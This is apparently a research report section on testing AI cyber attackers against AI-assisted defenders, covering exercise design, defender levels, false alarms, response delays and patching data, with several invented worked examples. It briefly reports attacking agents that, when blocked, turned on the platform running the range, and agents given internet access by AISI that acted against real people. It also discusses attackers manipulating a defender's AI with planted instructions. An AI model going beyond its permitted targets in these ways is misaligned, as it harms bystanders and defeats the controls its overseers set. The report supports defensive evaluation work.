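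The 2025 Locked Shields exercise had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, in 17 blue teams (CCDCOE, *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace*, 2025). About as many people took part in 2026, protecting air defence, electronic voting and other critical systems (SecurityWeek, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). AWS (2026), which supports the exercise, counted 16 blue teams and more than 8,000 attacks. The teams must also handle legal questions, public communication and national-level decisions (CCDCOE, *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). No simulator or AISI range includes these tasks.

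AI has only a small documented role in Locked Shields so far. CCDCOE listed "AI-driven narratives" among the new features of 2025, which sounds like part of the scenario rather than a tool for the defenders. Dynatrace's *Inside Locked Shields 2026* describes AI experimentation and blue-team defence at the Partners' Run, a related event in March 2026. The British exercise Defence Cyber Marvel comes closer to a contest with AI-assisted defenders. Garside, writing for the software company Elastic, says that the exercise's blue teams do everything from changing default passwords to running Elastic's AI-powered defence software. Referees score the teams on availability, detection, reporting and restoring systems.

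To measure what AI adds, the organisers of an annual cyber defence exercise could give AI tools to half of the teams, chosen at random. With 16 teams, the experiment could detect only a very large effect. Suppose that 7 of the 8 teams with AI kept their main systems running, compared with 3 of the 8 without it (invented numbers). Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so even this difference would not be statistically significant. The organisers would then have to wait a year to repeat the experiment. Scoring many separate attacks per team would help, although attacks on the same team are not independent.

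### Live networks and the ARTEMIS study

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compares how people and AI agents look for flaws in a university's computer science network, with the university's permission. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each, gave each an account with a student's permissions, and asked them to work for at least 10 hours. They also tested six existing AI agents and a new one, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel.

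Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and for the harm it could cause:

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

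ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues say that some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version used only GPT-5 and beat five of the ten. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so the study doesn't show that the best agent was much cheaper than a person. Both versions used 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken.

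Testing on the live network also revealed differences that a simpler test had missed. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored almost three times as many points with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. ARTEMIS could plan and keep notes over many hours, which matters more on a network of 8,000 machines than on a single machine. It was worse than people at using graphical interfaces, and it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found through one.

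The university's usual defences included firewalls, monthly scans for flaws and, on its more sensitive systems, intrusion detection. But the IT staff knew about the test, and they manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The number of flaws the agents found under these conditions therefore doesn't show how far they would have got if the staff had responded normally.

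The staff can recover some of this information with little extra work by letting a flagged action through and recording when they would have blocked it. The researchers can then report separately what each participant had found by that time. This would only be an estimate, since a participant who lost access might return and act more carefully.

Live tests are also hard to repeat. The university fixed all the flaws before publication, so a new model would face a different network. Supervision also took staff time, because a researcher watched every agent session and a member of the IT department monitored the network. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful significance tests.

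An organisation that wants to test its own systems may not need a study this large. In July 2026, AISI tried several models on its own research platform. One of them found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

Giving agents access to outside networks needs care even when the target is artificial. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave agents open internet access to make a range test more realistic, and some of them acted against real people and organisations. AISI is now tightening its network controls.

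### Checks of realism

Whatever the setting, testers can check a few features that strongly affect the result.

The test network should carry ordinary user traffic, because defenders have to find the attack within it. Suppose a company's network produces 100,000 events a day, of which 20 belong to an attacker (invented numbers). The monitoring software flags 90% of the hostile events and 1% of the harmless ones. The defender gets 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alerts are real. On a test network with no users, the same software would produce only the 18 real alerts, and even a poor defender would appear to perform very well.

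The alerts also have to work. *CybORG++* (2024) found that the simulator for the second CAGE Challenge sometimes failed to show the defender that an attacker had broken into a machine, which probably affected the strategies defenders learned. Before the first run, testers can launch a few known attacks and confirm that the right alerts reach the defender. They should also record the exact security product and its settings. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) points out that leading commercial products for protecting individual machines now contain AI components that make their own decisions. Two ranges that both have "endpoint detection" may therefore have very different defences.

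Attackers should pay a price for being noticed, such as losing access to a machine or having to start again. Even a small chance of detection adds up over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" carried an independent 5% chance of detection, and detection ended the attack, the chance of finishing unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that completes the undefended range in 60% of attempts would then succeed in about 12%. With a 2% chance per step, it would succeed in about 31%. (A model that knew about the penalty might act more quietly, or take fewer steps.)

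Some evidence suggests that stealth improves more slowly than other attack skills. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. It also had no success against fully hardened targets. A test range that doesn't penalise activity defenders could detect would not reveal the weakness in stealth.

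The layout should be new to the attacker, because a model may have seen descriptions of a well-known range in its training data, and developers may have tuned their agent on it. Testers can keep some networks secret, or move the target and rename the machines, and then see whether the score drops. The defender can be allowed to learn the layout beforehand, since real defenders know their own network. At Locked Shields 2026, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the teams had a training and familiarisation phase from 13 to 21 April before the two-day exercise. But a defender that has trained on only one network may have learned details that don't apply to others. In a single comparison by Rice and colleagues, a defender that trained on one layout was ahead at first but finished 70 points behind one that trained on changing layouts.

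Finally, a human team of known skill should attempt the same task. AISI estimated that "The Last Ones" would take a person 20 hours, after estimating 14 in an earlier paper. Timing a few professional teams would give a firmer reference and show whether the range is too easy. In the ARTEMIS study, all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access, so finding one on that network was not a sign of unusual skill for a person or an AI.

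## Choosing the defender's AI tools and level of adoption

An attacker could fare very differently against two organisations that both use AI for defence. One may have an AI agent that disconnects suspicious machines by itself, while the other has a single analyst who sometimes asks a chatbot about an error message. A *defender level* is a stated combination of the defender's AI model, tools, permissions and human staffing. Testers need to choose at least one level before the first run and describe it well enough for another team to rebuild it.

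### Five defender levels

Here is one way to set out the levels for a 30-machine office network (the details are invented):

| Level | AI model | Tools and data | Permissions | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | The network's existing passwords and firewalls | None | None |
| Conventional | None | Monitoring software with standard rules, covering all 30 machines | Analysts can block addresses, reset passwords and disconnect machines | Two analysts |
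| Advised | One named version, with a published prompt | As above, and the AI can search the monitoring records | The AI can only read and answer questions | Two analysts |
| Supervised | Same | As above, and the AI can draft commands | A command runs once an analyst approves it | Two analysts |
| Autonomous | Same | As above | The AI can block addresses and disconnect up to three office computers an hour; anything else needs approval | Two analysts |

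The number of analysts stays the same at every staffed level, so any difference in the results is probably due to the level of AI adoption. A company might buy an autonomous system to employ fewer people, but testers can measure the effect of that separately by repeating the autonomous runs with one analyst.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes CyberAlly, an AI analyst that is close to the supervised level. It joined the blue team in a cyber range exercise, where human analysts could approve its output or escalate the case. Some products combine two levels. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent sorts suspicious emails that employees report. It automatically closes those it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to an analyst with its advice. It therefore makes sense to list permissions for each action.

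A defending agent's permissions can matter more than the choice of model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also placed one defending agent on a single machine in the simulated 30-machine network where an undefended attack captured 20 flags. They tried three different placements, and the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags. The attacker captured none when one agent had full control of all the machines, which was the setup that cut off every server. Switching between two defending models changed these counts by at most one flag.

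The name of a defending system isn't enough to identify it. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP, the CAGE defender, with a slightly repaired version of its released training program. The released KEEP loses about 191 points per game. Three retrained copies lost 190, 219 and 317. Rice and colleagues want anyone who publishes a score to disclose five things:

- the exact file and code version of the defender, and whether it is the original or a retrained copy
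- the number of games, the random seeds and what the reported spread measures
- the scoring rule and the scenario
- the attacker
- whether counts of the defender's actions include orders that it never carried out.

None of the five published tables of results they checked fully covered even the first four points. For a language model, testers should also report the full prompt, the settings and the dates of the runs, because companies update their models. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, likewise warns that results depend on operating conditions and are comparable only when the settings match.

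### Rules for choosing the defender's model

Testers could follow any of four rules, which answer different questions:

| The defender gets | Question it answers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The same model as the attacker | Who gains if both sides get each new model at once? | Both sides may have the same blind spots |
| The best model on public sale | Can an organisation that buys the best available tools withstand this attacker? | Few organisations do this |
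| The best open-weight model | How well can an organisation defend itself if its data must stay in-house? | These models may be weaker |
| Whatever a typical organisation runs | What would happen to a typical organisation today? | It requires survey data, and practice changes quickly |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue for the first rule on the grounds that a test stays difficult if both sides improve together. However, the same model may not be equally good at attacking and defending. The smaller model in their study, alias2-mini, captured no flags when attacking eight simulated networks, but as a defender it did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the two networks where they tested it.

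The rule also assumes that attackers and defenders get the model on the same day. For a company about to release a new model, the best model already available is a more realistic choice for the defender, because most customers will need time to switch. If the company gives defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, it should also test the new model on the defending side.

Open-weight models are useful when an organisation can't send records of its network to an outside company. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite European data protection and cybersecurity law as reasons, though their employer makes alias2-mini for these customers. Open weights also help with reproducibility, since another team can keep a copy of the defender. Reproducibility is worth planning for, because Hack The Box has discontinued the attack-defence platform that hosted the matches in *Cybersecurity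 AI* and nobody can repeat them there.

Using a weaker model as the defender may make no difference on an easy network but a large difference on a harder one. On the range that modelled a technology company, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, much sooner than Opus 4.6. But it didn't change the company's passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over as many machines as it did with no defender, whereas Opus roughly halved the number. These are single runs, and the researchers developed the defender's prompt with Opus and did not adapt it for alias2-mini. A fair comparison would give each model a prompt that suits it.

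### Why an average defender can mislead

Suppose a country has 1,000 organisations of three types, and an attacker tries to break into each of them once:

| Type (invented numbers) | Organisations | Defender level | Attacker's success rate | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 300 | Autonomous | 2% | 6 |
| Manufacturers | 600 | Advised | 8% | 48 |
| Water companies | 100 | Conventional | 70% | 70 |
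| All | 1,000 | – | 12.4% | 124 |

If testers pick the manufacturers as the "average defender", they will measure a success rate of 8% and expect 80 break-ins instead of 124. The water companies make up a tenth of the organisations but account for 56% of the break-ins.

The weighted average of 12.4% is better, but it can still hide important differences between sectors. If next year's AI tools halve the attacker's success rate against banks and manufacturers, but the water companies don't buy any, the average falls to 9.7% even though the water supply is no safer.

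Attackers can also choose their targets. An attacker who wants to shut down any one water company can try five of them. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. Against five banks, it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Testers should publish the success rate for each type of organisation as well as the average. They should also say what the weights represent, since weighting by the number of people each organisation serves could give a very different average from weighting all organisations equally.

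### What defenders actually use

Filling in such a table for real organisations requires knowing how they use AI. The best field data come from a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over 10 months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), about 31% of the questions were about understanding commands and 22% about writing or editing text. SecurityBrief UK reported that analysts asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of the questions.

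These analysts were at the advised level, and they used the AI mostly for background information. But the study covers one organisation and an old model. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, an AI agent that its creators deployed as a companion for analysts. Over-reliance on AI was still a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 people who work in security operations centres. For now, a test that gives every defender an autonomous agent probably represents a small minority of organisations.

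### Evidence on what AI adds to defence

The most rigorous evidence on AI advice comes from randomised trials of Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, describes the first trials, in which participants summarised incidents, analysed scripts, wrote reports and chose responses. Analysts new to the job were 26% faster and 44% more accurate with the assistant, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) also reports gains in accuracy.

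Microsoft has an interest in these results, and its marketing material cites a trial alongside projected benefits for a fictional company. That doesn't invalidate the trials, but independent ones would be stronger evidence.

A later trial is more informative for contest design because it also tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Bono (2025) asked 167 professional analysts to sort 25 emails each in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. One group had no AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI had set that order.

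Bono, who works for Microsoft, found that the agent let analysts catch up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of this gain came from analysts skipping emails that the agent classified as harmless. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the original 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. The gain was about threefold with a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails.

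To study the effect of the agent's mistakes, Bono gave some malicious emails a false "harmless" verdict with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the false verdicts missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without AI missed 17%. Of the malicious emails the agent judged correctly, analysts who saw its verdicts missed 12%, while analysts without AI missed 18%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when the AI stops helping. Let *q* be the share of malicious emails that the agent wrongly clears. Then the share that gets past the defence is:

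- **No AI:** about 18%.
- **AI advises on every email:** 12% × (1 − *q*) + 46% × *q*.
- **AI closes the emails it considers harmless:** 12% × (1 − *q*) + 100% × *q*.

If the agent wrongly clears 5% of malicious emails, the defence misses 14% with advice and 16% with automatic closing, so both do slightly better than no AI. If the agent wrongly clears 30%, the defence misses 22% and 38%. Advice stops helping at a *q* of about 18%, and automatic closing at about 7%. (These break-even points are uncertain, because the difference between 12% and 18% was not statistically significant. They also ignore the time that analysts save, which they could spend on other threats.)

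The trial used emails that Microsoft employees had reported in ordinary work. An attacker who buys the same product could test many versions of an email and send only those the agent clears, which would make *q* much higher. The trial therefore gives good evidence about sorting everyday phishing emails, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to the agent.

#### Question-and-answer tests

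Other researchers test whether AI models understand the material that defenders work with. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) gives models reports about real attackers and records of what malicious software did in an isolated environment, then asks multiple-choice questions. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains that, on the stricter of the benchmark's two scores, a model must choose all the right options and no others. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) goes further by making an agent investigate attacks. The agent must search 57 tables of security records to answer questions from a set of 7,542.

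Testers can use these scores to shortlist defending models. But these tests are static baselines too, because no attacker responds to the model and a wrong answer doesn't cut off a real user's computer. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CyberSOCEval and a similar test show that reasoning models improve less on cybersecurity than on mathematics or coding. So a model that is much better at coding may be only a slightly better defender.

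#### Language models that defend simulated networks

Early results with language models in charge of the defence were poor. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, a team of agents running on GPT-4o-mini lost 2,547 points on average in the fourth CAGE Challenge. A team trained by reinforcement learning lost 493 and was about 100 times faster. Against one type of attacker, the language models did worse than no defender. The study used small language models and only two games per condition, and the models were not told how the game was scored.

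More recent results are much better. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, used another simulator, Cyberwheel, with up to 1,010 machines. They split the defence into two jobs: choosing which part of the network to protect, and choosing what to do there. These are the results on the largest network:

| Who chooses where / what to do | Steps in which the attacker gained a new foothold | Steps in which the attacker disrupted its target |
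|---|---|---|
| Trained program / trained program | 17.95% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B / trained program | 11.75% | 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B / Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B / same model | 14.45% | 11.60% |

Over a 100-step game, Llama let the attacker gain about one foothold, compared with 18 for the trained program. Llama had no training on the task, while the researchers trained the other program separately for each network. Three different language models got identical results to two decimal places when they chose only where to defend. Testers who restrict an AI to high-level advice may therefore see little benefit from a better model.

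The last row shows the risk of choosing a defender by its label. Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B, a security-specialised model the same size as Llama, did about as well as Llama on a network of 15 machines but far worse on the large one.

These results may not carry over to a live opponent, because the attacker followed a script and the defender had only three options: set up a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing. The experiment used 20 games per condition and a single random seed. The published rates also don't show how many healthy machines the defender isolated.

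### Attacks on the defender's AI

An AI tool that can read a company's records or run commands is also useful to an intruder. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency's history and attributes it to North Koreans.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) summarises Binance's account of the hack. In June, an employee who wanted an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers knew who worked on its wallet software. The hackers invited another engineer to a fake job interview and sent an "assignment" containing malicious code. On 20 October, they used one of Binance's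 internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the novelty was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. In his view, none of the other steps required an AI model. Landymore speculates that the hackers may still have used AI to fabricate the personal photos and videos that won the engineer's trust.

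A test that bars the attacker from interacting with the defender's AI would miss this kind of attack. The description of the defender should also cover every AI tool on the network, including coding assistants, because an intruder can use a tool whether or not the company bought it for security.

There still has to be a limit on what the attacker may target. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that when defenders blocked their attacking agents, some of the agents targeted the platform that ran the cyber range. The researchers had to forbid this in the agents' instructions, and they kept the two sides' files on separate machines so that the attacker couldn't read the defender's prompt. A sensible rule is that the attacker may target anything the simulated organisation would own, including its AI agents and their records, but not the equipment that runs the experiment.

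Evaluators should test each defender level both with and without attacks on the defender's AI. In an invented example, when such attacks are forbidden, the attacker succeeds in 15% of runs against an autonomous defender and 25% against a supervised one. When they are allowed, the rates rise to 35% and 28%, so the autonomous defender does better only when attacks on its AI are forbidden.

### When both sides use the same model family

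Models from the same family have similar training, so they may find the same flaws and overlook the same ones. This can distort a *mirror match*, in which the same model attacks and defends.

Suppose that a network has 100 flaws, and that the attacker's AI and the defender's AI can each find 60 of them. The defender goes first and patches all it finds. If the two sets of flaws are independent, the attacker can exploit 60 × 0.4 = 24. If both models find exactly the same flaws, the attacker can exploit none. If they overlap as little as possible, the attacker can exploit 40. In general, when the attacker finds a share *a* of the flaws and the defender a share *d*, the share left for the attacker is

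*a*(1 − *d*) − *c*

where *c*, the covariance, is the share that both find minus the share *ad* that both would find by chance. A mirror match with a high *c* makes the defence look stronger than it would be against an attacker with a different model.

Similarity between the two sides' models can also help the attacker. An attacker with a copy of the defender's model can ask it which actions look suspicious, or practise on it until a planted instruction works. Testers therefore can't tell in advance whether a test with the same model on both sides will be biased towards the attacker or the defender.

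They can measure the bias by taking two models from different families and running all four combinations:

| Attacker's success rate (invented numbers) | Defender uses model A | Defender uses model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses model A | 30% | 45% |
| Attacker uses model B | 50% | 35% |

The attacker's average success rate is 32.5% when both sides use the same model and 47.5% when they use different ones. Each model attacks once and defends once in both averages, so general differences in strength roughly cancel out. The difference of 15 percentage points is an estimate of how much the defender benefits from using the same model as the attacker.

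The matches in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* can't provide this estimate because Opus 4.6 was always the attacker and the two defending models differed in strength as well as family. An AI judge may also share blind spots with the attacker and defender. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reduced this risk by testing six models and using two judges from different families.

It also matters how similar the defenders are. Suppose the five water companies from the earlier example buy the same AI product, which is too weak to lower the attacker's 70% success rate. If the same attack now works against either all of them or none, the chance of at least one break-in falls from 99.8% to 70%, but the chance that all five are broken into rises from 17% to 70%.

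## Modelling the delays and limits of real defenders

*Defender friction* means the delays, errors and constraints that keep a real defender from using its tools at full strength. For example, a defending AI on a cyber range can disconnect a suspicious server within seconds. At a hospital, the same AI might need permission from a manager who is asleep, and the server might run a system that doctors need. Two organisations at the same defender level can have very different amounts of friction, so testers should set friction separately from defender level.

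| Source of friction | How to build it into an exercise |
|---|---|
| False alarms | Run simulated users who log in, move files and mistype passwords, and check that the monitoring software flags some of them |
| Incomplete inventories and logs | Leave a few machines out of the defender's documents, remove the sensors from others and delete old logs |
| Approval delays | Hold each risky command for a set time, or until a person playing the manager replies |
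| Patch testing | Make the defender wait for test results, or let it skip the tests and take the risk that a patch breaks something |
| Old systems | Include machines that can't run monitoring software or that have no patch available |
| Staff hours | Limit how many alarms people can check in an hour, and start some attacks at night |
| Duty to keep services running | Deduct points for every minute that a user can't work |

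Some simulators already model a few of these delays and limits. *Beyond CAGE* describes simulated users who set off false alarms. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) reports that restoring a machine takes five time steps in the fourth CAGE Challenge. A defender therefore can't clean the whole network at once.

An AI defender that needs a person's approval has to wait until somebody is at work. Staff hours are easy to leave out of a model because the AI itself runs around the clock. If the team works from 9 to 5 on weekdays, an attack that starts at a random moment has about 15 hours on average before anyone is there. An attacker who chooses when to start can get 64 hours by starting at 5 on Friday afternoon.

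### False alarms

On the invented network with 100,000 events a day, fewer than 2% of the alerts were real. Better monitoring software doesn't necessarily solve this. Imagine a larger company with a million events a day, only ten of them malicious (also invented). Its software flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 9.9 real alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

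9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

Even if the software caught all ten malicious events, still only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half to be real, it could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless events, a hundredth of the current rate.

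If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking all of them takes 84 hours a day. Two analysts working eight hours each can check 192 alarms, or 19%. If they choose at random, they have about an 88% chance of opening at least one real alarm, but they also have to recognise it among about 190 false ones.

An AI that sorts the alarms first could help a lot. Suppose it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones. About 50 false alarms and 9 real ones remain, so 15% are real, and one analyst can check them all in about five hours. On a test network without false alarms, the same AI could only dismiss real ones, so the defenders would seem better off without it.

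Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, found that false and missed alarms can change which defender performs best. They compared defending programs in a simulator they had modelled on a network in a cyber range. A simple rule-based defender did best when there were no false or missed alarms, but one of the defenders trained by reinforcement learning had the lowest costs when alarms were noisy.

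False alarms also limit how forcefully a defender should react. Acting on every alarm is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a compromise in which the defender waits before responding. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) examines the related harm of overestimating what the attacker knows or can do.

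A small calculation shows how the trade-off depends on the quality of the alarms. If disconnecting a server costs *c* points an hour, losing its data costs *L*, and an alarm has a probability *p* of being real, disconnecting the server is worthwhile for at most *pL*/*c* hours. With *c* = 2 and *L* = 100, that is half an hour when 1% of alarms are real and seven and a half hours when 15% are. (This assumes that disconnecting the server always saves the data.)

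### A race between attack and response

A simple model helps to show which delays matter most. The attacker needs some time to reach the target, with a mean of *A* hours, and the defender needs some time to stop the attack, with a mean of *D* hours. Whoever finishes first wins. Assume that the two times are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that each side's chance of finishing in the next minute stays the same however long it has been working. The attacker then finishes at a rate of 1/*A* per hour and the defender at a rate of 1/*D*, and the attacker's chance of winning is its share of the combined rate:

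(1/*A*) / (1/*A* + 1/*D*) = *D* / (*A* + *D*)

In the following invented example, the attack takes 4 hours on average:

| Detection | Approval | Carrying out the response | Total (*D*) | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | None | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 56% |
| 3 minutes | 4 hours | 30 minutes | 4 hours 33 minutes | 53% |
| 30 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 33% |
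| 3 minutes | None | 30 minutes | 33 minutes | 12% |

Adding a four-hour wait for approval raises the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 56%. If the company then buys an AI that detects intrusions ten times faster, the chance falls only to 53%, whereas shortening the wait to one hour lowers it to 33%.

Friction matters even more if AI speeds up both sides. Suppose that attacking, detecting and responding all become ten times faster. With no approval step, *A* is 0.4 hours, *D* is 0.1 hours, and the attacker still wins 20% of the time. But if the manager still takes four hours to give approval, *D* is 4.1 hours and the attacker wins 91% of the time. An exercise that leaves out approval delays would therefore show no change in the attacker's chances, even though they had risen greatly against any organisation that has those delays.

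The model is only a rough guide. It treats the approval time as random, but if the wait is always four hours, the attacker wins 71% of the time instead of 56%. Faster detection still helps very little, lowering this to 68%. The formula also assumes that the defender eventually notices every attack and that one response ends it. If the defender never notices 10% of attacks, the attacker's chance of winning without an approval step rises from 20% to 28%.

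The two times also aren't independent. An attacker in a hurry is easier to detect, and one who sees the defender responding may speed up or hide. Testers can use the model to choose which delays to vary, but they still need to measure win rates in actual runs.

An approval step could change the outcome of a match. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the Opus 4.6 defender on the military-grade network noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. If the defender had needed to wait four hours for approval, containment would have taken almost five hours, longer than the attacker needed to take over three machines when there was no defender. The firewall rules the defender set up during its 30-minute head start would also have come too late.

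### Measured delays

Testers can base some of these settings on published data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes data on how organisations fix software flaws that attackers are known to use. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives more detail from Qualys, a security company that contributed over a billion patching records to the report. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises the year's investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

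| Measure | 2025 | Year before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix such a flaw completely | 43 days | 32 days | Verizon |
| Share of such flaws that organisations fixed completely | 26% | 38% | Verizon |
| Share of instances still open 28 days after the US government listed the flaw | 35% | 27% | Abbasi |
| Median time from detecting an instance to closing it | 9 days | 9 days | Abbasi |
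| Median time that an intruder was present before discovery | 14 days | 11 days | Kutscher |
| The same for espionage | 122 days | – | Kutscher |
| Share of intrusions that the victim detected first | 52% | 43% | Kutscher |

The medians of 43 and 9 days probably differ because an instance is one flaw on one machine, while a complete fix has to cover every machine with that flaw. For an exercise, the share of instances still unfixed is more useful than either median. If all 30 machines on a network started with the same flaw, 10 or 11 would still have it after four weeks.

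Abbasi also reports that about 9% of instances have no prospect of closing soon. If each of the 30 machines has a 9% chance of staying open, there is a 94% chance that at least one will, and an attacker may need only one.

The race model uses the mean response time, but Mandiant's intrusion time of 14 days is a median. For an exponential distribution, a median of 14 days corresponds to a mean of about 20, which would give the attacker a 99% chance of winning with a four-hour attack. This is far too pessimistic for attacks in general, since an attack that the defender stops within minutes is unlikely to lead to a Mandiant investigation.

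Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* also reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Testers could include an attack whose second stage starts immediately, without making every attack work that way.

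Even perfect patching can't prevent every attack. Mandiant estimates that, on average, attackers began using a flaw seven days before its patch came out. Some spies hid on routers and similar devices, which usually can't run monitoring software. In some cases they stayed for nearly 400 days, while companies typically keep logs for only 90. A realistic exercise therefore needs at least one flaw without a patch and a few machines that the defender can't monitor.

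All these numbers describe past attackers and defenders. Verizon's data end in November 2025 and Mandiant's in December, before the stronger AI models of 2026. The defenders' delays are reasonable starting values for a defender that hasn't changed its procedures, but the attack times may be much too long for a current AI agent.

### The cost of acting fast

An obvious response is to patch immediately without testing. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

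The NSA's outage is the most clearly linked to urgent patching. In October, after AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, organisations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to come back up after patching. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees that evening and staggered their arrival the next day, because logins put the most strain on the network. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, cites a source who said that classified work continued unimpeded. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, reports that the network appeared to be working again three days after the outage began.

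The other outages are weaker evidence. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had started installing in the summer, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Still, experts in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) think rushed patching was probably a major factor overall. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One expert said emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

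Whether a company should skip testing a patch depends on the flaw it fixes. Let *r* be the chance that an untested patch causes an outage, *O* the loss from an outage and *B* the loss from a break-in. Skipping the tests makes sense if the chance of a break-in during the testing period is greater than *rO*/*B*. As an invented example, if *r* is 2%, an outage loses the company two days of work and a break-in loses it 20, the threshold is 0.2%.

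A flaw that criminals already use widely could easily exceed this, but most flaws probably don't. The Straits Times reports that researchers and companies had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, of which 1,363 had known attacks. The chance that one of these attacks hits a particular company in a particular week is smaller still.

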